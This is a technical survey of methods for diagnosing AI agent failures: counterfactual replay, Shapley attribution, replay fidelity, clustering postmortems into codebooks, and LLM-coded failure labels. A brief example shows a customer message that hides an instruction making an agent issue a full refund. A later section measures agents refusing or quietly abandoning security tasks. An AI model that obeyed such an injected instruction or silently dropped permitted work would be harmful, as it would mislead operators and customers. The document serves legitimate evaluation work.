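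To exclude failures that would go away by themselves, Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, and then only if replaying its own action at its first irreversible step led to success at most once in five tries. The remaining 62 failures averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens. The diagnosing model read the task, the agent's instructions and the complete run, but not the checker's reasons. It could choose any step but only one action, and the software removed or shortened free text so that the model couldn't pass instructions to the agent.

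Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model diagnoses best. All 13 did far better than the placebo, but the best repaired only about half of the failures.

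For five of the 62 failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct. Causal repair averaged +13.4 points on the 13 failures where the checker found three or more kinds of error, compared with +73.5 points on the 12 where it found a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

Canale and Soulis also tested the rule of always choosing the last step, a positional baseline that scores well against some sets of labels. They forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step but let it choose the action. Its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1. It kept more than half its score because some runs are missing only a final action. When models chose the last step without being forced to, the agent succeeded 90% of the time.

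Individual diagnoses were much less stable than a model's average score. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice with the same prompt, and its average scores were +37.1 and +33.5. It chose the same step both times in only 74% of the failures, and its causal repair on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. Anyone relying on the diagnosis of a single failure could have the model write it twice and, if the two differ, replay the run with each suggested correction.

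The results have limits. The agents that failed were small models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the tasks came from one synthetic environment, and the logs are far shorter than those of many long tasks. The four Claude diagnosers ran below their highest reasoning setting because their reasoning would have exceeded the output limit. When Canale and Soulis raised the limit for Claude Haiku 5.5, its score rose by 15.2 points to +47.4, so the other Claude models' scores are probably too low as well.

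It is also unclear whether the method works as well on strong agents. Qwen 3.8 Flash made 210 first attempts at one type of task and produced only three failures that it tended to repeat. On replay, it recovered from those by itself 60% to 80% of the time. When the placebo rate is 80%, even a perfect correction can improve on it by only 20 percentage points, and an analyst would need many continuations to distinguish that from chance.

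A model that diagnosed failures well after a run did not always intervene well during one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene during the run than when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. Three other models showed no significant gap.

### A repair that works may not be the earliest cause

In the late-delivery run, an order lookup at step 34 and a new email at step 43 both helped. Canale and Soulis illustrate the general case with an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent either read the policy or issue the right amount repairs the run. The headphone refund follows the same pattern.

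Replay shows that a change at a given step is enough to rescue the run. To find the earliest cause, an analyst also has to test earlier suspect steps, but changing the action at one of these steps may rescue the run even if the agent did nothing wrong there. For example, opening the current policy at step 2 could rescue the run, even though it would have been reasonable to wait until step 10. Somebody still has to judge whether the original action was a mistake.

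A model can even find a repair without identifying what the agent got wrong. In 33 of the ReplayRCA failures, some of the information was in images. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can't read images, but they still scored +39.4 and +42.4 on these failures, within the range of the other models. A good correction often only had to make the agent open the image. In 17 of those runs, the agent had never opened an image.

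When a failed run can be repaired at more than one step, an analyst counting causes of failure needs a fixed rule for choosing between successful repairs before counting. Otherwise, the analyst might file the same run under "wrong amount" after repairing it at the payment step, or under "outdated source" after repairing it at the policy step. The choice matters less to someone who only wants the agent to work.

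### Letting the agent decide again

ReplayRCA needs a model to propose a better action, but the method in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) can work without one. It restores the agent's context at a step and has the same model, with the same instructions, make the decision again. The agent then continues to the end, and the software repeats this many times to estimate how often the bad outcome occurs. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, it depended on what the agent happened to decide at or after that step. The software can also force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the context or switch to another model.

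Resampling a step also resamples the steps after it, so an early step can seem to cause a failure that depends on a later decision. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup may prevent the refund half the time, but only because the agent also makes the later decision again. Shah therefore selects the latest step where resampling still has a statistically clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision to refund, because resampling the tool call no longer changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues select the earliest step whose correction would prevent the failure, so the two rules can lead to different steps in the same run.

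Testing one step at a time also fails when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ stay as they were and the agent decides all the others again. The Shapley value of step $i$ is the average increase in $v$ when step $i$ joins the fixed steps, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ steps could join:

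$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in the order.

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Then $v$ is 0.09 with neither step held fixed, 0.3 with one held fixed and 1 with both. The first step held fixed adds 0.21, and the second adds 0.7. Each step comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $(0.21+0.7)/2=0.455$. Together they account for 0.91, the difference between certain failure and the 9% chance of failure when both steps are resampled. If the analyst instead resampled each step while keeping the other one wrong, each would appear to have an effect of 0.7, and the sum of 1.4 would be too high.

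In a test with the same total of 0.91, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. This shows that the calculation works, but the tests used small artificial models with known causes, not real agent failures. The number of possible orders of the steps also grows rapidly with the length of the run, so the software tries only a sample of them.

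Resampling can also miss the step that caused a failure, which matters for postmortems. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, resampling doesn't correct it, and the step appears to have no effect. Resampling therefore works best for intermittent failures. For a consistent mistake, the analyst has to supply a different action, as in ReplayRCA.

### Editing a message or a plan

In a system of several agents, the suspected cause is often an instruction from one agent to another. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such diagnoses by rewriting the instruction. A language model first divides the log into trials, each starting where the system makes a new plan, and proposes a faulty step for each trial. It then edits either the coordinating agent's plan or its message to another agent. The system runs three times from a saved checkpoint with that edit.

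The outcome falls into one of four classes. A diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is partially validated if fewer than two succeed but at least two carry out the edit and advance by more than 20% of the milestones in a human solution. It is refuted if at least two runs carry out the edit without advancing that far. Everything else is inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. These are the results for Magentic-One with GPT-4o on three sets of questions that require web research or files:

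| Questions | Trials tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

One refuted diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again did not help. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues later added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, after which DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases.

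DoVer has no placebo test that resumes the run with the original message. If an agent recovered by itself 27.7% of the time, as in ReplayRCA's random-step test, it would succeed in at least two of three runs about 19% of the time, and DoVer would then validate a useless edit. That rate is higher than the 15% to 16% of diagnoses DoVer validated on the two harder sets. DoVer's agents may recover by themselves much less than 27.7% of the time, since they were given other tasks and used another model, but without a placebo we can't tell how many validations were due to chance. A refuted diagnosis may also be right if the edit was too weak.

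Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same run. They reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.

### Should a causal claim require a replay?

In the position paper *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history, such as an earlier error, should test that explanation by running the agent again. A finished log can show that the error came before the failure, but the same error may be just as common in runs that succeed. They cite a well-known study of multi-agent failures in which verification failures were frequent even in successful runs. They propose restoring the agent to a point partway through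 the run, changing only the part of its history that the explanation blames, and comparing what happens with and without the change.

They also want researchers to measure whether the restored run behaves like the original, and to publish the result as a "replay certificate". In their own experiment, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies were identical to the saved state and behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they added it, every copy matched the original.

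Comparing a restored run with the original is safer than comparing restored copies with each other, since the copies can all share the same error. It is less certain how much such errors matter for real agents, because the experiment used a fixed script that retried failed tools, with no language model, and the final grade never changed. In a placebo comparison, both sides also start from the same restored state, so the comparison remains fair even if that state differs slightly from the one in the log.

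Hidden state can still change what an agent is able to do. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before every interaction raised that to 68. Most of the replays that didn't match differed only in the text of an expiry time. A more worrying difference appeared in a run that passed every check under both settings. An access token from earlier in the run still worked after a logout in one replay but not in the other, so the same attempt to change a playlist succeeded in only one of them.

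Many runs can't be restored. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs because the agents' messages alone don't contain enough information. They had to run the tasks again with a checkpoint at every step, and adding the checkpoints took considerable engineering. Live websites can also respond differently during a replay. In one SymTrace replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Runs that send emails or make payments need a simulated environment, because a replay would otherwise send the emails or make the payments again.

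A hosted model can respond differently to the same request, even with a fixed seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model unchanged, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. A single replay with a hosted model therefore proves little, so an analyst has to compare success rates over several continuations.

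Failures by omission are different because there is no wrong action to replace. If the agent never sent an email, the analyst can insert the email at almost any point before the end, and many of those points will work. Replay can then confirm that the missing email caused the failure, but it gives no reason to blame one step over another. Runs that use up their budget through inefficiency are even harder to test, and Canale and Soulis excluded them because a single action can't fix inefficiency.

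Earlier steps take more computation to test because each new run has more steps left to complete. For a run of 200 steps with a suspect at step 50, five continuations and five placebos take about 1,500 new steps, more than seven times the original run. A suspect at step 180 needs only about 200. Late steps are therefore tempting to test, although they are more likely to be symptoms.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method of attribution that doesn't replay every failure, if researchers had validated it on a representative set of replayed failures and reported its error. An analyst with 1,000 postmortems could therefore replay the suggested corrections for a random 50 and report how many did better than the placebo. If the analyst can restore only some of those runs, the result applies only to them, and the analyst should also report how many could not be tested.

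## Grouping postmortems into recurring failure types

A developer with 1,000 postmortems still has to find out which failures recur, because one fix may prevent many of them. Usually, a language model first writes notes on the failures (open coding), and then either the model or a clustering program sorts the notes into the categories of a draft codebook (axial coding).

### From postmortems to a draft codebook

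The work has seven steps:

1. Write one note for each distinct error, with its run and step number.
2. Group the notes that describe the same kind of error.
3. Name and define each group.
4. Merge groups that need the same repair, and split groups that need different ones.
5. Open the logs behind some members of each group and check that the error really occurred.
6. Put the notes that fit nowhere on a list of their own.
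7. Write up each group as a code in the draft codebook.

A note that covers two errors, such as an outdated policy and a missing email, belongs in two groups, but most clustering programs put it in only one.

Writing notes before choosing categories seems to make people more consistent. *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), a blog post by Atla, a company that makes software for detecting agent errors, describes expert annotators reviewing about 50 failed τ-Bench runs, or some 700 steps. Atla measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The annotators agreed well on which steps were wrong (0.865) but hardly at all when they chose the type of error from a fixed list (0.094). When they wrote free-text critiques that Atla later classified by meaning, agreement was 0.759.

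The figure may be low partly because that particular list was badly designed. Atla also doesn't say who or what classified the critiques. If one model classified them all, some of the agreement would come from that model's consistency.

Atla also had a language model write critiques. Reviewers agreed with 88.5% of the locations it flagged but with only 64.3% of the critiques, so about a third of the critiques would be doubtful when they reached the grouping stage. Atla had tuned the model to flag too many steps rather than too few because later stages can discard false alarms, but clustering alone won't discard them. If a model repeatedly flags the same harmless behaviour, its critiques will be similar and form a group, and someone will have to read the logs to discover that the group contains no real failures.

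Some practitioners would give the model a smaller role. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, advises building the categories from human review instead of asking a model to invent them. He describes a tool that updates the list of failure types while a person annotates logs, and searches earlier logs for each new type. Without that search, which is easy to forget, a type that the annotator first noticed in the 80th log will seem absent from the first 79.

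### Ten notes, two groupings

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent fails in ten runs, with one error in each. The notes could look like this:

| No. | Note | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened 300 orders one by one in the browser instead of using order search | Timeout | Wrong tool chosen |
| 2 | Payment service did not respond | Timeout | Service outage |
| 3 | Took the price from the catalogue instead of the order record | Wrong amount | Wrong tool chosen |
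| 4 | Sent the same rejected payment request 60 times | Timeout | Repeated a failed call |
| 5 | Applied the 2024 refund policy | Wrong amount | Outdated source |
| 6 | Searched by name instead of order number and refunded a namesake | Wrong customer | Wrong tool chosen |
| 7 | Emailed the warehouse and waited instead of using the stock tool | Timeout | Wrong tool chosen |
| 8 | Used last year's delivery charges | Wrong amount | Outdated source |
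| 9 | Closed the case without emailing the customer | Missing email | Step omitted |
| 10 | Payment service went down during the run | Timeout | Service outage |

Half the failures are timeouts when grouped by symptom, but the obvious fix, a longer time limit, wouldn't work for all of them. It might help runs 1 and 7, if the agent eventually finishes. It won't help run 4, where the agent would keep resending the rejected request, and it will help runs 2 and 10 only if the payment service recovers in time.

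When the failures are grouped by cause, the largest group is "wrong tool chosen", with four failures. Clearer tool descriptions could prevent all four, two of which were not timeouts. An engineer with time for one repair should therefore start with those descriptions, even though timeouts are more common. If the order tools and the stock tool need separate changes, the group should be split into one for the order tools (notes 1, 3 and 6) and one for the stock tool (note 7). The order tools would still be the largest group.

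Grouping failures by cause is less reliable than grouping them by symptom, because the cause is usually an inference. A timeout is recorded in the run's metadata, whereas "wrong tool chosen" comes from a postmortem that may have identified the wrong step. Both are worth recording in separate columns, so that an analyst who later doubts the causes still has reliable groups by symptom and can see which causes were assigned within each group.

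The wording of the notes partly determines whether a program groups failures by symptom or by cause. If five notes begin with "Timed out because", those shared words make the program more likely to group them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its assistant, Claude, where the question given to the summarising model affects which conversations end up close together. The simplest solution is to have the model write each failure's symptom and cause in separate fields, then group by one field at a time.

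### Clustering the notes as vectors

The first way to group the notes uses an embedding model, which converts each note into a long list of numbers, or vector. Notes with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A clustering program then groups nearby vectors, and a language model names each group.

Clio works like this. It analyses what people ask Claude for, not failures, but Tamkin and colleagues describe its procedure and tests in unusual detail. A small model first summarises each conversation in at most two sentences. An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, and a program groups them by k-means, which looks for the $k$ groups that minimise

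$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of note $i$, $c(i)$ is the group it belongs to, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of that group's vectors, called its centre. The program starts with $k$ provisional centres, often chosen at random. It assigns each note to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its notes' vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Different starting centres can lead to different groups. The analyst also has to choose $k$, and the program must put every note in a group.

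Because the formula adds up squared distances over all notes, k-means tends to merge rare failures into larger groups. Suppose 200 notes describe two variants of a common failure, 100 of each, and every note is at distance 1 from the point midway between the variants. Three more notes describe a rare failure, at distance 5 from that point and at right angles to the line between the variants. With $k=2$, giving the rare failure its own group and keeping the variants together produces a total of $200\times1^2=200$. Separating the variants and adding the rare notes to one of them produces a total of about 76. K-means will therefore return the second grouping, even if the two variants need the same repair and the rare failure needs a different one.

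Density clustering avoids some of this. Programs such as HDBSCAN group notes that are close together and leave the rest as "noise", so the analyst chooses a minimum group size instead of $k$. A code example from Future AGI, which publishes guides to error analysis, sets the minimum at 20 and recommends investigating the noise last. With 200 notes, a failure that accounts for 5% of them has only ten members, too few to form a group at that setting. That failure could be the easiest to fix, so with a small set of notes it makes more sense to lower the minimum and read the noise early.

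Practitioners disagree about which clustering method is better. Atla clusters its critiques with a method that doesn't require a fixed number of groups. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but mainly use k-means, because they found that conversations form a continuum rather than well-separated clusters. They give no figures for this comparison. Failures probably form a continuum too, since "opened an old policy" overlaps with "did not check the date". Density clustering works best when there are gaps between groups.

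Clio names a group by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 random summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The model must write a name that fits the first set and distinguishes it from the second. This method is worth copying when naming groups of failures. A model given only notes 5 and 8 from the shop might call them "policy and pricing errors", which would also fit note 3. If it is also given note 3 as a nearby note from outside the group, it is more likely to write "uses an outdated document".

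### Asking a model for the categories

The second way is to have a language model propose the categories. The model reads the notes in batches and suggests several categories for each batch, with definitions. Another model call merges the suggestions and removes duplicates. The model then assigns each note to one of the remaining categories, and finally renames each category to fit its notes.

With this method, the model can follow an instruction such as "group by the repair that each error needs", which a clustering program cannot do because it uses only the distances between vectors. Merging is the weak point because models tend to replace several distinct themes with one general one. The first proposals also depend on which notes share a batch. If the three notes on a rare failure fall into three different batches, the model may never get enough of them in one call to propose a category.

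Clio uses this method for the upper levels of its hierarchy, where the problem is that thousands of small clusters won't fit in one prompt. It first groups similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, so related clusters usually reach the model together. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood while also seeing the nearest clusters outside it. It then merges duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories. Clio shuffles the list of categories before each assignment so that their order doesn't bias the choice. The target number of categories $n_l$ at each level follows from

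$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

where $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 small clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the ratio is $(10/1000)^{1/2}=0.1$, so the middle level should have about 100 categories. The prompts let Claude deviate from the target by up to half.

Both approaches existed before researchers applied them to agent failures. Tamkin and colleagues cite LLooM, a 2024 tool for finding concepts in text, as a system similar to Clio. TopicGPT, from the same period, prompts a model to propose topics from sample documents, merges near-duplicates and assigns each document to a topic. LLooM and TopicGPT were built for general text, where a document's topic is usually visible in its words. The cause of an agent's failure is often not visible in the text, so a tool that groups documents well by topic won't necessarily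 group failures well by cause.

### How Docent groups runs

Users of Docent, Transluce's log-analysis tool, used to write a rubric describing the behaviour they wanted to find. Docent then searched the runs for it, clustered the results and recorded which cluster each result belonged to. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this as the main workflow.

In the current version, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user's coding agent writes a script that combines database queries with model calls. Each row a query returns becomes one call. For example, if a query selects 100 logs, a model reads each log in a separate call and describes any attempt to open a file that doesn't exist. A second query then collects the 100 descriptions into a single row, so a model can read them together in one call and group them by root cause.

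The script can then use the proposed names as the only permitted labels in another pass. A fixed list makes the labels easy to count, but the analyst should include "none of these" as an option, or the model will have to put every unusual failure in an existing category.

A single call that reads all the descriptions may also produce categories that are too broad. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends dividing each category until it is specific enough to give a developer a clear next step. The researchers in the InterCode case did this when they regrouped the "missing program" failures by program.

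Each further division adds sorting errors. If 90% of notes land in the right group at each of three levels, only about 73% ($0.9^3$) will be in the right group at the lowest level. The groups also shrink, and a category with three notes may be specific enough to act on but too small to matter. Transluce's sample prompt therefore calls for failure types that are both prevalent and actionable.

### How well the two methods work

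Atla compared two ways of finding failure patterns in critiques. In the first, it put many critiques into a single prompt and asked a language model for the patterns. In the second, it converted the critiques into vectors, clustered them, and had a model write one pattern for each cluster. It adjusted both methods to give five to ten groups.

The single prompt produced sensible but vague patterns, such as "inappropriate handoffs". Clustering separated handoffs to an agent that didn't exist from failures to hand off to a support agent. The first problem needs a correct list of agents, and the second needs a clearer rule on when to ask for help.

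Over two rounds of review, three annotators agreed on criteria for what makes a pattern specific. Atla then adjusted a model judge to match their labels on a small dataset and used it to score the patterns from both methods. The clustering approach scored 87.5% for specificity and the single prompt scored 54.7%.

Atla ran this test itself, on a method that it uses in its product, and doesn't give the number of critiques or patterns. The judge had a recall of only 0.714 on the small dataset, and Atla doesn't report the judge's precision. Specificity also depends on how a pattern is worded, so a specific pattern can still describe only half the notes in its group.

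The comparison also changes both the use of vectors and the way the work is divided. With the single prompt, one call had to sort all the critiques and name every group, whereas the clustering approach gave the model one group at a time. Much of the gain might come from that division instead of from the vectors. A fairer comparison would have a model propose categories from batches, merge them, assign the critiques, and then name each category in a separate call. Until someone tests that, Atla's result is a good reason to avoid putting everything in one prompt but only weak evidence for using vectors.

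Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on a much larger scale. They checked 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters by hand, and on average 97% of the conversations in a cluster clearly belonged there. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% to the right topic.

In the second test, however, Clio received the 20 correct topics and only had to match its own clusters to them. When it had to find the top-level categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Such a mixed category would be useless for planning repairs. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a set of harmful topics, partly because some of those topics overlapped. Types of agent failure overlap too, so Clio's accuracy on them would probably be below 94%.

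The main weakness of the summaries was that they sometimes left out subjects when a conversation was long and covered several. Agent logs are usually much longer than conversations and often contain several errors, so a two-sentence summary of a run could easily omit the error that caused the failure.

Clio also deletes clusters with too few conversations or users, to protect privacy. Anyone who adapts Clio to group failures should switch this off, because it would remove the rare types that are hardest to find by reading.

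The choice between the methods is unlikely to depend on cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens costs $48.81, of which $45 is for the summaries. Summaries take up an even larger share of the cost with agent logs. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, reading 1,000 notes of 100 tokens costs 20 cents, compared with $400 for 1,000 full logs. An analyst can therefore afford to try both methods on the same notes and compare the groups.

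### Sorting failures into categories written in advance

An analyst can also write the categories first instead of grouping the postmortems. Sun and colleagues did this in the second stage of *Agents' Last Exam*. GPT-4o read the analysis card for each failure of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and classified the failure using a two-level list of categories in its prompt. The paper calls the result a failure taxonomy, but GPT-4o did not derive the categories from the cards.

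| Main category in the prompt | Subcategory | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Domain knowledge gap | 25% |
| Understanding | Hallucination or fabrication | 6% |
| Approach | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Approach | Incomplete or abandoned | 17% |
| Execution | Output format error | 10% |
| Execution | Implementation bug | 8% |
| Infrastructure | Failure of the graphical interface or browser | 4% |
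| Infrastructure | Timeout or lack of resources | Excluded |

Sun and colleagues report totals of 47% for approach, 31% for understanding and 22% for execution. The execution total includes the 4% for interface failures, which the prompt lists under infrastructure. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the 152 public tasks, so the percentages describe at most about 130 failures. The 4% is therefore roughly five runs.

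The subcategories don't support the paper's conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. The paper bases this on understanding and approach together accounting for about three quarters of the failures, but domain knowledge gaps make up only 25%. The largest subcategory is wrong strategy, a label the prompt reserves for agents that broke explicit constraints or chose a fundamentally wrong method for reasons other than ignorance of the domain.

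The two categories also overlap. GPT-4o had to choose "domain knowledge gap" if an expert would have avoided the mistake, which is true of most mistakes, including many wrong strategies. Sun and colleagues don't describe any human check of the labels. The choice of label affects what a developer would do next, since a lack of professional knowledge might call for reference material or training, while ignored constraints might only need a check before the agent submits its work.

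They excluded timeouts because they consider them a limit of the environment. Some surely are, but a timeout is a symptom, and in the shop example the agent's own decisions caused three of the five timeouts. Assigning those runs to their causes would have been more informative than leaving them out.

Categories written in advance make it easier to compare one model with another, and they don't depend on a clustering program's starting point. A published codebook such as MAST, which lists failure types for multi-agent systems, has the same advantages. But restricting a model to such a list prevents it from identifying failure types that nobody anticipated. An analyst can reduce this risk by first grouping a sample of notes without the list, then comparing the groups with it.

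### Checking the groups

**Repeat the grouping.** The analyst runs the whole procedure again with another random seed, and then with another model, and compares the memberships. The names may differ even when the members are the same, so the groups have to be matched first. Atla uses the Hungarian algorithm for a related purpose. It finds the one-to-one pairing of groups that gives the largest total overlap. The overlap of two groups $A$ and $B$ can be measured by the Jaccard index, the number of notes in both groups divided by the number in either:

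$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A second attempt at the ten shop notes might give this result:

| First grouping | Second grouping | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool chosen: 1, 3, 6, 7 | Wrong tool: 1, 6, 7 | 0.75 |
| Outdated source: 5, 8 | Wrong information used: 3, 5, 8 | 0.67 |
| Service outage: 2, 10 | Payment problems: 2, 4, 10 | 0.67 |
| Repeated a failed call: 4 | No partner | 0 |
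| Step omitted: 9 | Step omitted: 9 | 1 |

Eight of the ten notes stay in matching groups, but notes 3 and 4 move. Note 3 fits both "wrong tool" and "wrong information", so the codebook needs a rule for such cases. Note 4 is now in a group about payment problems, although fixing the payment service would not stop the agent from repeating a rejected request 60 times.

The overall overlap between two attempts can be misleading if one group is very large. If both attempts put the same 90 of 100 notes in one group, the overlap will be high even if the other ten move around at random, so it is better to check each group separately. Rerunning the same script in Docent isn't a valid test, because Docent reuses the stored result of any step whose inputs and settings haven't changed. The analyst has to change something, such as the model or the order of the notes.

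**A person can check the groups by placing notes blind.** Stable groups can still be wrong, because a model may repeat the same misunderstanding every time. The person sorts a random sample of notes using the group definitions and the option "none of these", without seeing the model's placements. Tamkin and colleagues' manual review was easier to pass, because reviewers saw each conversation in its assigned cluster and judged whether it belonged there. People tend to accept a plausible placement that they might not have chosen themselves.

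The sample can be small, but the result will then be imprecise. If the person and the model agree on 40 of 50 notes, the agreement rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A second person should sort the same notes into the failure types. If the two people disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the model, the definitions need rewriting before the disagreements can be treated as model errors.

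Rare failures are most likely to be hidden in the largest groups. To find them, an analyst can read the notes farthest from the centre of each large group, or cluster that group again by itself. For a stricter test, the analyst can write five nearly identical notes about an invented failure, mix them with several hundred real ones, and see whether the five form their own group, are labelled as noise or are absorbed into a larger group. If they are absorbed, notes about five real failures would probably be absorbed too, because their wording would vary more.

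Notes that fit no failure type are also worth reading. Some are errors in the postmortems, some are the first examples of a new type, and others are simple bugs that happened once. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, a guide from a company that makes software for recording and evaluating model outputs, separates failures that one prompt change will fix from those that will need an automatic check in future. A one-off bug should be fixed, but it doesn't need its own failure type.

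### Adding new runs

A repaired agent fails in new ways, so the groups need updating. The quickest method is to convert each new note into a vector and add it to the nearest existing group, which Atla does automatically. Even a new type of failure will have a nearest group, so the program should leave a note ungrouped if it is farther from that group's centre than, say, 95% of the current members.

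Reclustering everything from scratch can reveal new failure types but makes it hard to follow the old ones. Atla reclusters at intervals and uses the Hungarian algorithm to match the new groups with the old, so it can find new types while still tracking existing ones. In its example, after the number of runs from a coding agent had grown by about 30%, one group had merged into another and a new one had appeared.

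Matching shows which groups correspond, but not whether their meaning has stayed the same. If "wrong tool chosen" absorbs a neighbouring group, its count will rise even if the agent hasn't become worse at choosing tools. Anyone comparing an agent before and after a repair should therefore freeze the codebook and use it for both sets of runs.

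## Applying failure codes and correcting the counts

With a finished codebook, an LLM coder can read every run and record which failure types occurred. The total of these labels includes runs that the coder flagged wrongly and leaves out failures that it missed. An analyst can use a few hundred human labels to measure both kinds of error and correct the total.

### A complete codebook entry

This invented entry defines one failure type of the shop's customer-service agent:

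| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Outdated source |
| Definition | The agent relies on a document or record that a newer version has replaced, and the old content changes the result. |
| Include | The agent could have reached the newer version through its tools or the task files. |
| Exclude | The agent opens the old version but acts on the current one. The environment contains only the old version (use "faulty environment"). The information is current but comes from the wrong place (use "wrong tool chosen"). |
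| Example | The agent opens the 2024 refund policy and deducts a fee that the March 2026 policy doesn't contain. |
| Near miss | The agent takes the price from the catalogue instead of the order record. The catalogue is up to date, so the code is "wrong tool chosen". |
| Evidence | The step that opens the old version, the step that uses it, and the location of the newer version. |
| Counting | Once per run, however often the agent uses the old version. |

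The exclusions and the near miss are the most useful parts because coders seldom disagree about typical cases. Here the near miss determines how to code the catalogue note, which was put in different groups in the two attempts to group the shop's failures.

Codes work best when they describe something a reader can see in the log. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 errors into seven causes and agreed on 29, which the paper attributes to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. Agreement in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began at a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were ambiguous and raters interpreted the finer failure types differently. The three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reached 0.85 after five rounds of labelling. They agreed more easily on whether a code file contradicted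 a report than on the quality of an agent's thinking, so the paper treats its codes for quality of thinking as less certain.

A codebook can also be missing a necessary code. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a good test for this. Three annotators read each of 200 failed runs and described what had gone wrong before they saw any codes. The researchers then checked how many of these descriptions fitted the codebook, and the annotators applied the codes only after that check.

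### Prompting the coder

Dubois and colleagues publish the full prompt of their refusal coder, which they built for security puzzles after text searches had missed many refusals. It assigns one of four labels to a run:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent makes an honest attempt at the task. |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses at some point but still makes real progress. |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without saying so, or abandons it as unsolvable. |
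| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task. |

The coder reads the whole log and also gives a yes/no answer on whether the agent refused. The researchers decided against stopping at the first refusal because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the coder sometimes carried on solving the puzzle instead of grading the log. To prevent this, the researchers advise telling the coder plainly that its job is to grade a log, and marking where the log begins and ends.

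They report an F1 score of 0.998 on the yes/no question and 99.0% accuracy on the four labels, from 400 runs. It isn't clear which model achieved this, because they first name GPT-5 as the model they validated and then credit the scores to Sonnet 4. The 400 runs also don't match their statement that they labelled 25% of their data, which would be about 312 of the 1,247 logs they describe. One researcher supplied the human labels. After seeing the results, the researchers added abandoned tasks to the definition of indirect refusal and tested the coder on the same validation set again, so the second test was not independent.

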